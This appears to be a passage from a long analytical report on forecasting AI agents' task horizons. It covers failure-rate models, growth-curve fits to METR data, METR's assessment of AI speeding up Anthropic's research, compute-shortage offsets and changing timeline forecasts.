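The same commenter made another argument, which applies to much shorter horizons. If an AI system can do one-day tasks but not ten-day tasks, it must lack some skill that only the longer tasks need, and there are probably few such skills. Moving from six-minute to one-hour tasks requires learning to plan, test and find one's own errors, but someone who can run a one-day project already has most of the skills needed for a ten-day project. If AI systems learn skills at a steady rate, the later doublings should take less time.

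Other commenters doubted the steady rate. There are fewer examples of long projects than of short ones, so the last skills may take the longest to learn. A longer project may also need a higher level of the same skill, such as keeping track of what is already done.

The difficulty curve that Nguyen and Fithian fitted to METR's data allows a partial test of the skills argument. If the argument applied to the tasks METR has measured, the curve should level off as tasks get longer. Instead, after a flat stretch that ends at 30 minutes, it climbs at a roughly steady rate up to the longest tasks. There is no sign that one-day tasks are nearly as easy for AI systems as half-day ones, though the data don't cover ten-day tasks.

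The argument also assumes that AI systems fail at long tasks because they lack a skill. They may instead have all the skills and fail because a long task offers more chances to make a mistake.

### Ord's constant failure rate

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, built the constant-risk model on this second explanation. If an agent is equally likely to fail in every minute of human working time, its chance of completing a task of length *t* is

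$$S(t) = e^{-\lambda t} = 2^{-t/h}$$

where *λ* is the failure rate and *h* = ln 2/*λ* is the 50% horizon. Like the half-life of a radioactive atom, *h* is the length over which the chance of survival halves. An agent with a horizon of one day has a 50% chance of completing Monday's work but only a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

The 80% horizon is the length at which *S*(*t*) equals 0.8:

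$$t_{80} = h \times \log_2\!\left(\frac{1}{0.8}\right) \approx 0.32\,h$$

The 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon because three stretches of work, each with an 80% chance of success, have a 0.8³, or about 51%, chance of all succeeding. By the same formula, the 99% horizon is about one seventieth of the 50% horizon.

The model also explains why METR found nearly the same doubling time at 50% and 80% success, since halving the failure rate doubles both horizons. The model alone does not imply faster-than-exponential growth, because if developers halve the failure rate at regular intervals, horizons grow exponentially.

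The measured ratios are all lower than 0.32:

| | 80% horizon | 50% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15 minutes | 59 minutes | 0.25 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27 minutes | 4 hours 49 minutes | 0.09 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 3.1 hours | At least 16 hours | 0.19 or less |

A low ratio means that agents fail more often on short tasks than Ord's model predicts. However, both horizons come from a single fitted curve. METR acknowledges that improving on tasks a model usually fails can therefore shorten its 80% horizon, because the whole curve becomes flatter. The ratios are thus weak evidence against a constant failure rate.

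### Recovering from mistakes

A constant failure rate suggests that agents are bad at repairing their own mistakes. Suppose an agent makes one potentially fatal mistake per hour of human work and repairs a fixed share of them. The rest are fatal, so its 50% horizon is ln 2 divided by the unrepaired share:

| Mistakes repaired | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| 90% | 7 hours |
| 95% | 14 hours |
| 99% | 69 hours |
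| 99.6% | 173 hours |
| 100% | No limit |

Task horizons would grow faster than exponentially if the share of mistakes that models repair rose by a fixed number of percentage points each year. Going from 90% to 95% would double the horizon, and going from 95% to 100% would remove the limit. If training instead keeps halving the share left unrepaired at regular intervals, growth stays exponential. Error rates in machine learning usually shrink by a constant factor rather than a constant amount, so exponential growth seems more likely.

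Recovery could also make the failure rate fall during a task, for instance if an agent that writes good tests early catches more of its later mistakes. Ord noticed something like this in METR's contractors, whose success rate was about 50% at 1.5 hours and still above 20% at 12 hours. With a constant failure rate, it would have been below 0.5% at 12 hours, which is eight half-lives. Mixing people of different abilities could produce the same pattern.

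Hamilton (2026) tested for a changing failure rate with a Weibull curve, which adds one parameter, *k*:

$$S(t) = 2^{-(t/h)^k}$$

When *k* is 1, this is Ord's model. When *k* is below 1, the failure rate falls as the task goes on. Hamilton got about 0.37 for people and 0.6 to 0.9 for the best AI models. This persuaded Ord to give up the constant rate, as Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, explained in February 2026. The difference is large far from the 50% horizon:

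| | Success at a tenth of the 50% horizon | Success at ten times the 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Constant failure rate (*k* = 1) | 93% | 0.1% |
| AI systems (*k* = 0.6) | 84% | 6% |
| People (*k* = 0.37) | 74% | 20% |

The last column is the success rate on a work-month for an agent with a 50% horizon of just under 17 hours. Learning to recover as people do would raise that rate from 6% to 20% without changing the 50% horizon. But Hamilton found no tendency for *k* to fall as models improved. Longer horizons came from a lower failure rate throughout the task. The Weibull curve also fits METR's data no better than METR's own logistic curve.

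Zhao (2026) shows in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that such curves cannot establish a falling failure rate, because tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. Suppose an agent has a half-life of one hour on half of all tasks and ten hours on the other half. Its failure rate is constant within every task, but its overall success rate drops by 28% over the first hour and by only 7% between hours 10 and 11, because by then it has failed nearly all the hard tasks.

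Zhao separates the two explanations by using repeated runs of the same task. If the failure rate is constant, two runs of a four-hour task should both succeed about as often as one run of an eight-hour task. The matching single task is longer than eight hours if the rate falls during a task, or shorter if the rate rises. In METR's public data, no model showed clear evidence of a falling rate. For the five strongest models in the older release, the results pointed to a rising one. In TH1.1 this result disappeared when Zhao used only tasks that people had timed, and the method relies on assumptions that can't be checked with the data.

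### What shorter doublings do to the date

Forecasters often describe faster-than-exponential growth with a single parameter, the ratio *r* of each doubling time to the one before. If the first doubling takes *D* months, *n* doublings take

$$D\,(1 + r + r^2 + \dots + r^{\,n-1}) = D\,\frac{1-r^n}{1-r}$$

If the first doubling of the task horizon takes time *D*, and each later doubling takes *r* times as long as the one before, then for *r* below 1 the total time never exceeds *D*/(1 − *r*). With a first doubling of 4 months and each one 10% shorter than the last, that limit is 40 months, at which point the horizon is infinite.

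| Doublings | Horizon, starting from 16 hours | Each 10% longer | All equal | Each 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.5 work-months | 18.6 months | 16 months | 13.8 months |
| 7 | 1 work-year | 38 months | 28 months | 21 months |
| 14 | 130 work-years | 112 months | 56 months | 31 months |
| Infinitely many | No limit | Never | Never | 40 months |

A work-month is only 3.4 doublings from 16 hours, so the three assumptions give similar times of 15, 13.5 and 12 months. Counting from April 2026, agents would reach a work-month between April and July 2027. The choice of assumption matters more for requests from OpenAI's own researchers, where 6.2 doublings remained in October 2026. With a first doubling of five months, agents would reach a work-month on those requests in autumn 2028 if each doubling is 10% shorter than the last, in spring 2029 if all are equal, and in early 2030 if each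 is 10% longer.

Thomas Kwa, the lead author of METR's 2025 paper, accepts that horizons will probably grow faster than exponentially at some point, but objects that there is little data on how much faster. The AI Futures Project's timelines model sets this with a parameter called the doubling difficulty growth factor. Kwa points out that changing it can move the model's date for an automated coder, a system that could take over an AI company's programming, from 2028 to 2050. One of the model's developers replied that the date can move even further, since the parameter also allows doublings to get longer. With that developer's other settings, plain exponential growth puts the automated coder in 2035.

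A statistical reanalysis by Moss (2026), *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, supports Kwa's point. Moss fitted four growth curves to the TH1.1 data: an exponential, two that can rise faster, and one that levels off. All four fitted about equally well. The average date for reaching a 50% horizon of one month was September 2028 for the exponential and November 2027, ten months earlier, for the faster of the two accelerating curves. For a horizon of 125 years, the gap was about two and a half years. The curve that levels off almost never reached one month. Moss also tried a curve that becomes infinite on a particular date, but the data did not change the estimate of that date from Moss's initial assumption.

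Stronger models have come out since, so the gaps between Moss's dates are more useful than the dates themselves. Kwa replied that the models from 2019 to 2023, which TH1.1 mostly leaves out, would probably favour an exponential or a slightly faster curve. When Moss added those models, the four curve shapes still fitted about equally well.

### The case for an S-curve

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) defend the levelling-off curve in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* They fitted an S-curve to METR's horizon estimates for 15 leading models up to November 2025. Its inflection point, where growth stops speeding up and starts to slow, was 6 June 2025.

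They also propose a reason, using a second model in which the horizon is the product of two abilities, one from the base model and one from training it to reason. Each ability follows its own S-curve, and when one levels off, the rapid rise of the other keeps the horizon growing almost exponentially. The aircraft speed record grew similarly, as propellers gave way to turbojets and then to ramjets, until nobody had enough reason to develop a successor. They estimate that base models passed their inflection point in November 2024 and that reasoning would pass its own in June 2026. Horizons would then level off without another breakthrough on the scale of reasoning.

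The single S-curve has already failed. An S-curve reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point, in this case June 2025, when the best models had horizons of an hour and a half to two hours. That implies a ceiling of roughly three to four hours, but Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours in February 2026, the month the paper came out. The miss is partly due to Ge and colleagues minimising squared errors in the horizon itself, while METR uses its logarithm. A 20-minute error on GPT-5 therefore counts 25 times as much as a 4-minute error on GPT-4, even though 4 minutes is GPT-4's entire horizon, so a handful of models from 2025 determined the result.

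The two-part model is harder to dismiss, because its forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026, and by then the best models were at or beyond the longest horizons TH1.1 can reliably measure. One piece of evidence against it is that OpenAI's pretraining loss began to fall much faster in 2026, when the two-part model predicts that base models would be levelling off. Ge and colleagues consider both their model and continued exponential growth plausible.

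*The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, a blog essay from May 2026, argues that every exponential ends, but seldom at the moment someone analyses it. For a trend whose causes nobody understands, the essay suggests assuming that it will last about as long again as it already has. The chance that a trend of age *T* survives another *x* years is then *T*/(*T* + *x*). A trend that began in 2019 is seven years old, so its chance of breaking within two years is 2/9, or 22%. Its chance of breaking within the 13.5 months it would take to go from a 16-hour horizon to a work-month is about 14%.

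That figure depends on the start date. The essay's rule counts from the last time the trend changed shape, and METR's data suggest that growth sped up in 2024. Counting from 2024 raises the chance of a break before task horizons reach one work-month to about 36%, and the break could as easily be an acceleration as a slowdown.

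## Whether AI doing AI research can offset a compute shortage

AI systems that speed up AI research are the most obvious thing that could make task horizons grow faster. They could also offset slower growth in compute if they improved methods quickly enough. In November 2026, METR published an unusually detailed outside assessment of how much AI is speeding up research at one leading laboratory, Anthropic.

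### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's staff worked with Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). They interviewed about 15 key employees and saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, as well as data on training compute, headcount and spending on running agents. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. thezvi quotes METR as saying it would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

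The main public evidence is Anthropic's internal version of Epoch AI's capabilities index. METR estimates that the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). An earlier Anthropic estimate was 1.7, and METR's is higher because it includes models that Anthropic has not released, three of which finished training between July and October, as The Indian Express reports. METR repeated the analysis with other statistical methods, with other benchmarks and with some models left out. Nearly every version gave about two, according to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems).

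METR attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, though it considers this number very uncertain and thinks other causes probably played a large role in late 2025. If Anthropic's pace is now 1.9 times what it was, AI would account for about 0.7 of the 0.9 increase, and without AI the company would move at about 1.2 times its old pace. METR is more confident that training compute did not start growing faster.

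METR also looked for bottlenecks in algorithms, training compute, experiment compute and data. It saw no evidence of a significant one in the next 12 months, but it has little confidence in this finding, and its view changed several times as it received more information. Anthropic also expects to get many more chips, so the finding doesn't test how the company would cope without them.

Anthropic was allowed to remove anything non-public from METR's roughly 100-page report, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The missing parts include the detailed list of data, the analysis of bottlenecks, forecasts for future models, and the reasons for thinking that AI is causing the continuing acceleration. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. He said that publishing what drives the speed-up would risk giving other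 developers a roadmap for going faster (statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026).

Outsiders can therefore check the index fairly well, but they have to trust METR on AI's share of the acceleration and on bottlenecks, which matter more for predicting the effects of a shortage. According to thezvi, METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, which is one reason to give its judgement some weight.

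### The laboratories' own measures

Anthropic reports that Claude did almost none of the company's research work from end to end at the start of 2026, but about a quarter of it by August, under human supervision. It also reports that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024.

Coding is only part of research, so eight times as much code yields less than eight times as much research. As a rough illustration, if coding had a weight of one half in research and everything else stayed the same, output would rise by a factor of the square root of eight, or about 2.8. Kwa (2026) applied several economic models to the eightfold figure, and all of them implied that each researcher's output would at least double, provided that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, though others at METR disagree.

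Anthropic's staff give much higher figures. In informal Slack polls in October, users of the best internal model put their productivity at about 12 times what it would be without AI, twice the gain they had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treats these polls as very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company by the same amount. In May, METR (2026) had already criticised the use of a staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report, citing the small sample, the framing and the difficulty of getting calibrated answers to such questions.

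Survey answers also depend on whether the question asks about speed or value. In METR's own survey of AI use (METR, 2026), respondents reported a median threefold gain in speed but only a 1.4- to 2-fold gain in the value of their work. They put the gain in value at 1.3-fold for March 2025 and twofold for March 2026, and expected 2.5-fold by March 2027. These estimates rise steadily but are far below the figures from Anthropic.

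Anthropic's safety policy also includes a threshold for accelerated research. A company meets it by making, or expecting to make, two years of normal progress in one, with automation plausibly responsible for a substantial part (Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). In its public risk report in August, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private version and thinks the public version understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

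On 10 November, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. This claim is partly a forecast, based on what Anthropic expects from future models and its overall rate of progress. Anthropic has not said which future models it means or how much acceleration it expects from them. A document dated 9 November says that Anthropic's newest released model had probably not met the threshold.

OpenAI's most detailed measure is the share of researchers' requests that agents complete. That share is rising but is still below half for tasks of two to four hours.

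### Other explanations for the acceleration

Anthropic was spending more on almost everything during the same months. According to Naam, the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration, and they leave open how much came from AI. Anthropic's revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $1.2 billion a year earlier, so it could pay for more inputs. The National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* reports that the company's contractual obligations come to $895.4 billion, but most of those payments are still to come and can't explain progress in the past year.

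METR's finding about training compute does not answer this objection. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, an essay by an OpenAI employee, points out that coding, designing experiments and producing synthetic data all run on inference compute, which every leading lab has expanded enormously.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, makes a similar argument about research compute. When AI makes researchers faster, each unit of compute for testing their ideas becomes more valuable, so Anthropic had a strong incentive to expand that compute as well. Tadepalli uses a model in which software progress is proportional to

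$$\text{labour}^{0.55} \times \text{research compute}^{0.45}$$

Tripling the rate of progress would take 7.4 times as much labour if research compute stayed fixed, but only three times as much if compute also tripled. In the second case, labour accounts for 55% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. Applying that fraction to METR's 80% gives AI a 44% share, and Tadepalli also puts AI's share below half. The argument's weak point is that the increase in research compute is inferred from Anthropic's incentives.

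Some of the acceleration may not be real, or may not last. Toby Ord notes that Claude Mythos came from a much larger training run, which usually brings a one-off jump in ability. He gets an acceleration of about 1.4 after allowing for that jump. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replies that METR relied mainly on the evidence Anthropic removed. METR says that evidence made it take the higher figure more seriously.

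Anthropic may also have been catching up. Its acceleration looks smaller when its models are compared with other companies' models instead of its own earlier ones, and a company that starts behind can copy methods others have found. METR's alternative explanation is that Anthropic had tuned its models less closely to the tests. Tadepalli checked the catch-up argument against public data, hoping to cast doubt on METR's result, but was convinced by METR. Catching up doesn't extend the horizon of the best models, however, until the company passes its rivals.

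The index also relies on tasks that are easy to check, so METR accepts that it may overstate the real improvement. METR also accepts that progress during the baseline period may have been unusually slow. In some fields, the index could instead understate improvement. Mathematics scores have not started rising much faster, even though AI systems have begun to solve famous open problems.

METR assessed only one company, whose compute was growing quickly during that time. The results are good evidence that AI now speeds up research, and Ord's 1.4 is a reasonable cautious figure for the speedup. But nobody has yet seen AI make up for scarce compute at a leading laboratory, so estimating whether it could requires a model of how research works.

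### From doubled progress to tenfold labour

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates how much AI must be adding to research labour if it has doubled Anthropic's progress. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted report.

Cotra's calculation begins with effective compute. Growth in training compute did not speed up, so all of the acceleration must come from better algorithms. If algorithms normally provide half of all progress, they have to improve three times as fast to double the overall rate. If they provide two-thirds, 2.5 times is enough. Cotra settles on a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the speed-up and about AI's share of it.

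She then assumes that labour matters as much as experiment compute. Under this assumption, algorithmic progress is proportional to the square root of labour, as long as experiment compute follows its earlier trend. Making progress 2 to 3 times as fast therefore takes 4 to 9 times as much labour.

Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner. To keep the new pace without extra compute, labour must keep growing faster than before. After several months of acceleration, Cotra's estimate of the labour needed rises to about ten times, though she considers this very uncertain. Anthropic's staff reported a similar gain of 12-fold, but their answers are too unreliable to confirm her estimate.

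Tenfold labour in this sense means that every researcher does everything, including thinking, reading and writing, ten times as fast. Hiring ten times as many people would achieve much less, because they would have to coordinate and many would duplicate one another's work. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* defines a fourfold gain from AI as one where the company would be equally happy to lose the AI and have its technical staff work four times as fast instead. When the post appeared, Greenblatt thought a fourfold gain very unlikely. He had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, and after METR's report he said he had been seriously wrong.

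The result depends heavily on the weight of labour:

| Weight of labour in research | Labour needed for algorithms to improve twice as fast | Three times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| One third | 8 times | 27 times |
| One half (Cotra) | 4 times | 9 times |
| 0.55 (Tadepalli) | 3.5 times | 7.4 times |
| Two thirds | 2.8 times | 5.2 times |

The size of the acceleration matters as much. If we use Ord's figure of 1.4 times instead of 2, and algorithms provide half of normal progress, algorithms would need to improve only 1.8 times as fast as normal, which takes about 3.2 times as much labour.

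### How much labour would replace the missing compute

The same reasoning gives the amount of labour a developer would need to keep up its pace during a compute shortage. Suppose compute for training and experiments grows fivefold a year and research labour grows 1.65-fold. Labour and experiments have equal weight, and a given rise in research input eventually produces an equal percentage rise in algorithmic efficiency (the compute-only model's estimate for OpenAI was 0.95, close to the 1 assumed here). If *g* is the continuous growth rate of compute and *g*<sub>L</sub> that of labour, the growth rate of effective compute is

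$$g + \tfrac{1}{2}g + \tfrac{1}{2}g_L = 1.5\,g + 0.5\,g_L$$

The lone *g* is training compute, and the two halves are the contributions of experiments and labour to better algorithms. With ln 5 ≈ 1.61 and ln 1.65 ≈ 0.50, the total is 2.66. If the growth rate of compute halves, to about 2.2-fold a year, then keeping the total at 2.66 requires

$$g_L = \frac{2.66 - 1.5 \times 0.805}{0.5} \approx 2.91$$

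which is growth of about 18-fold a year. The figure is so high because compute contributes three times as much as labour for the same rate of growth, once through training and again through experiments. It would be about 8-fold if labour had a weight of two thirds, and 92-fold if it had a weight of one third.

Hiring already provides the 1.65-fold growth, so AI would have to multiply each researcher's output by a further 11 every year, for a total gain of 125-fold after two years and about 1,400-fold after three. A single tenfold gain, as in Cotra's estimate, would eventually make algorithms about 3.2 times as efficient. Each year of halved compute growth leaves a developer with 3.3 times less effective compute than it would otherwise have, so the tenfold gain would make up for slightly less than one year of shortage.

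A partial offset would still help. The table below applies the shortage, starting in January 2028, to the task horizon for requests from OpenAI's own researchers. That horizon doubles every five months and would reach a work-month in spring 2029 without the shortage.

| Growth of research labour per year | Doubling time during the shortage | Horizon reaches a work-month |
|---|---|---|
| 1.65-fold | 9.1 months | Mid-2030 |
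| 5-fold | 6.6 months | Autumn 2029 |
| 10-fold | 5.6 months | Summer 2029 |
| 18-fold | 5 months | Spring 2029 |
| 50-fold | 4.2 months | Early 2029 |

These dates assume that horizons follow effective compute and that all the labour growth behind the present five-month doubling time came from hiring. If AI already provides some of that growth, labour would have to grow even faster than the table shows. But fivefold labour growth a year would remove more than half of the delay, though a full offset would require much faster growth.

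Research labour could grow tenfold or more in a year. If Cotra's tenfold gain built up entirely in the year from October 2025, Anthropic's research labour grew about 16-fold in that year, including hiring. If AI had already doubled researchers' output by the start of that year, the growth was about 8-fold. Both figures are inferred from the observed acceleration and the assumption of equal weights.

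### Whether labour can replace experiments

Fixed weights like these set the elasticity of substitution between labour and experiments at exactly one. A more general formula for research output is

$$Y = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}L^{\rho} + \tfrac{1}{2}E^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}, \qquad \sigma = \frac{1}{1-\rho}$$

where *L* is labour, *E* is experiment compute, both measured relative to their starting levels, and *σ* is the elasticity. The table shows what extra labour would do to the pace of algorithmic progress if experiment compute stayed fixed, before ideas become harder to find.

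| Elasticity | 10 times the labour | 100 times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No gain | No gain |
| 0.5 | 1.8 times | 1.98 times |
| 1 | 3.2 times | 10 times |
| 2.58 | 4.6 times | 35 times |

At an elasticity of 0.5, even unlimited labour could only double the pace. Whitfill and Wu's two estimates for AI companies, 2.58 and roughly zero, are so far apart that any row of the table could be right.

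METR's result could narrow this range. If Anthropic's algorithms are improving 2.5 to 3 times as fast while experiment compute has stayed on its old path, an elasticity of 0.5 is too low, because it would allow at most a doubling of speed. But if experiment compute also grew faster, as Tadepalli argues, a low elasticity is still possible. METR saw relevant data, but Anthropic removed the analysis.

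Public comments from Anthropic's researchers are compatible with either case. One researcher told METR that promising directions had emerged because "people can spam 10 ideas at Claude and just see what sticks". Trying ten ideas instead of one normally takes more compute. If the agents worked mainly by testing more ideas, a compute shortage would take away much of their advantage. They would be a better substitute for compute if they could rule out bad ideas in advance, find bugs before a large run, or get the same answer from a smaller experiment.

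### Agents also run on chips

A chip shortage would limit the supply of AI labour too. A developer that runs more agents has fewer chips left for training and experiments, unless each agent needs less compute to run.

Epoch AI estimates that the cost of the same work falls five- to tenfold a year. Cheaper chips explain about 1.3-fold of that, so the compute needed falls by a factor of about 4 to 8 a year. If a developer's compute grows 2.2-fold a year and agents keep a constant share of it, the developer could run roughly 8 to 17 times as many equally capable agents as the year before. The upper end of that range is close to the 18-fold growth needed for a full offset.

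In practice, the gain would probably be smaller. Running more copies of an agent helps less than running one agent proportionally faster, for the same reason that ten researchers do not do ten times the work of one. Some of the fall in cost also comes from algorithmic progress, which a compute shortage would slow. However, the calculation leaves out that newer agents will be more capable as well as cheaper.

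If compute stopped growing and human staff stayed the same, progress could continue only if the AI agents' own research kept increasing AI labour. With equal weights on labour and compute, each doubling of algorithmic efficiency would have to quadruple research labour. The same chips could run twice as many agents, so each agent would also have to become twice as useful. If agents improved by less than that, each round of improvement would take longer than the last.

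In September, before METR's assessment, Naam estimated in *Where's the “intelligence explosion”?* that the actual feedback loop would need to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. A weaker loop still adds to progress that has other causes. If *s* is the loop's strength as a fraction of the strength needed to sustain itself, the loop multiplies the steady rate of algorithmic progress by 1/(1 − *s*). Naam's range would put *s* between 0.1 and 0.2, which makes progress only 11 to 25% faster. If AI feedback alone had permanently tripled Anthropic's rate of algorithmic progress, *s* would be about two-thirds.

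Timing could explain part of this difference. When agents suddenly improve, research speeds up at once, but the easy ideas they make available run out later. Research in Anthropic's first year with much better agents may therefore have moved faster than the same agents could sustain. Faster growth in experiment compute would also make the estimate overstate the loop's strength.

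## How forecasters weigh shortages against acceleration

Forecasters have to guess how strongly AI research will speed itself up and when chips, electricity or money will run short. They combine these guesses differently, and their dates range from 2027 to 2050, partly because they are predicting different things. An AI system could reach a 50% horizon of one work-month on METR's tasks years before any system can replace an AI company's researchers or outperform professionals in every office job.

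The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, forecasts capability milestones rather than time horizons. A company has an automated coder when it would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. It has a superhuman AI researcher when it would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. A later milestone, "top-expert-dominating AI", is AI that could automate all white-collar work.

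Nobody knows what time horizon an automated coder needs. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, list this among the "huge weaknesses" of their original method, which used METR's horizons to set the threshold. They aren't sure that any finite horizon would be enough. They now prefer to extrapolate coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up an AI company's programmers. They estimate how quickly uplift minus one doubles, then extend that growth until uplift reaches the level of an automated coder. As a hypothetical example, suppose programmers work 1.5 times as fast with AI, so uplift minus one is 0.5. If that doubled every six months, they would work 3 times as fast after one year and 9 times as fast after two.

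### Horizon forecasts and the results

The curve published with *AI 2027* in April 2025 was the boldest of the forecasts that predict time horizons. Kokotajlo and his colleagues allowed for a doubling time of about four months, for later doublings to come faster, and for AI systems to speed up research before they could outperform human programmers. They projected an 80% horizon of 4 hours at the end of 2025.

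*tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) reported in August 2025 that GPT-5 had an 80% horizon of 25 minutes. One commenter called this strong evidence against the curve and couldn't see how any model would do eight times better that year. The commenter was right about 2025. Claude Opus 4.5, which had the longest 50% horizon at the end of the year, had an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, a ninth of what the curve predicted. But Claude Mythos Preview reached an 80% horizon of three to four hours in April 2026, so the curve was only about four months early.

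The forecast curve has since pulled further ahead of the best models, reaching tasks of several months by November 2026, according to *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. Even if the models' 80% horizon has doubled every 3.6 months since April, it was about 17 hours that November, more than four doublings short of a two-month task. At that rate, it would take another 15 months to reach two months. A forecast in which each doubling is faster than the last can be nearly right at four hours and more than a year off soon afterwards.

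METR's own staff were more cautious. Ten to twelve of them answered a very rough poll in late 2025, when the longest measured 50% horizon was 2 hours 42 minutes. On average, they gave a 68% chance that the longest horizon would pass 16 hours by the end of 2026, and a 29% chance that it would pass 32 hours. They also gave about a 60% chance that METR would still be reporting a comparable figure.

In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast was 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40. Claude Opus 4.6 came out a few weeks later. METR's suite then had 19 software tasks that it estimated would take a person more than eight hours, and the model solved 14 of them at least some of the time. Cotra explained on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, that she no longer found it plausible that agents would still fail half of all 24-hour tasks after ten more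 months of progress, and she raised her guess for the same date to more than 100 hours.

| Forecast for the end of 2026 | 50% horizon | Doubling time it required |
|---|---|---|
| METR staff, late 2025 | A little over 20 hours | 4.6 months |
| Cotra, January 2026 | 24 hours | 5.7 months |
| Cotra, February 2026 | Over 100 hours | At most 3.5 months |

The best available figures for late 2026 are Todd's estimate of 30 to 40 hours and Faisal's report that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks of about a work week. On these figures, the METR staff forecast and Cotra's January forecast were each too low by less than one doubling. Cotra thought the January forecast "much too conservative" after a month, but it looks better than the one that replaced it. These conclusions are provisional because Todd's estimate is indirect and METR's newer suite isn't comparable with the one Cotra had in mind.

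Cotra had another reason to expect very long horizons. Her colleague Tom suggested measuring a task by the calendar time a large team would need, instead of the time one person would spend working on it. The two are almost the same for a one-hour bug fix, but a team can finish a year of one person's work much sooner. If team time is the better measure of difficulty, AI systems will move quickly through the longest tasks on METR's scale. Cotra doubts that this will fully work, since dividing up a six-month project well enough might be a two-month task.

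Milestones that require more reliability also now look closer. In August 2025, ryan_greenblatt thought AI systems were unlikely to complete one-month tasks with 80% reliability by the start of 2028. If task horizons double every four months, AI systems would now reach that level just a few weeks late.

Research projects are a harder test than software tasks, and METR's pilot study *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* gives a much longer timeline for them. It forecasts that, if trends hold, AI agents might match human researchers on challenging months-long projects "in under a decade".

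### The AI Futures Project's changing dates

According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, coding agents in the original scenario begin to speed up AI research substantially in 2027, pass human level in the middle of that year and lead to superintelligence by early 2028. Kokotajlo's own median for artificial general intelligence (AGI) was already 2028 when the scenario came out.

The forecasters then moved their dates later. *AI 2027 Update*, by FutureSearch, which had been more conservative from the start, shows three of them moving towards FutureSearch's position during 2025. By December, the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than the earlier models had. Much of the change came from a lower estimate of how much AI would speed up research before it fully automated coding.

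In early 2026, Kokotajlo again brought forward his median forecast for an automated coder, from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his by a similar amount (AI Futures Project, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). In August, Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029, and Lifland's median was about 2030.

METR's assessment of Anthropic changed forecasts the most. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) take it to mean that AI has progressed about 1.7 times as fast as its historical rate. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given such a speedup less than a 4% chance of happening by November. All of them now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027, and they give top-expert-dominating AI a 35 to 65% chance of arriving before 2028.

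They reached these dates by several methods.

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Keep only the runs of their existing model that match a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |
| Extend recent gains in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in research uplift per point of the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI does | Late 2027 |
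| Tom Davidson's simple model of research feedback | Some time in 2027 |
| Extend workers' own reports of productivity gains | Mid-2028 |

Research taste is skill at choosing which ideas and experiments to pursue. Davidson's result holds only if better software can keep the feedback going without more compute. Several of the methods draw on Anthropic's figures or on METR's reading of them, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among six independent results would be. The February date also moves later if the model has to match a second observation, that AI was speeding up progress only 1.2-fold in May.

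Shortages hardly affect these dates. Most of the methods extend recent progress, which assumes that compute will keep growing much as it has. That is fairly safe for a date in 2027, because the most serious limits on power and spending are likely to come in 2028 or later. The 2027 forecasts depend far more on whether METR's result is right and applies beyond Anthropic.

OpenAI's data support continued fast growth in horizons but show little sign of an approaching explosion. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* reports that the best models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on OpenAI's internal version of Epoch AI's index, compared with Epoch AI's own estimate of 14 points a year since late 2024. That rate is 17% faster, far from a doubling. Progress in OpenAI's models may have already sped up in 2024, which would partly explain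 why the later acceleration is small. At about five points per doubling of the 80% horizon, the two rates correspond to doubling times of 3.7 and 4.3 months.

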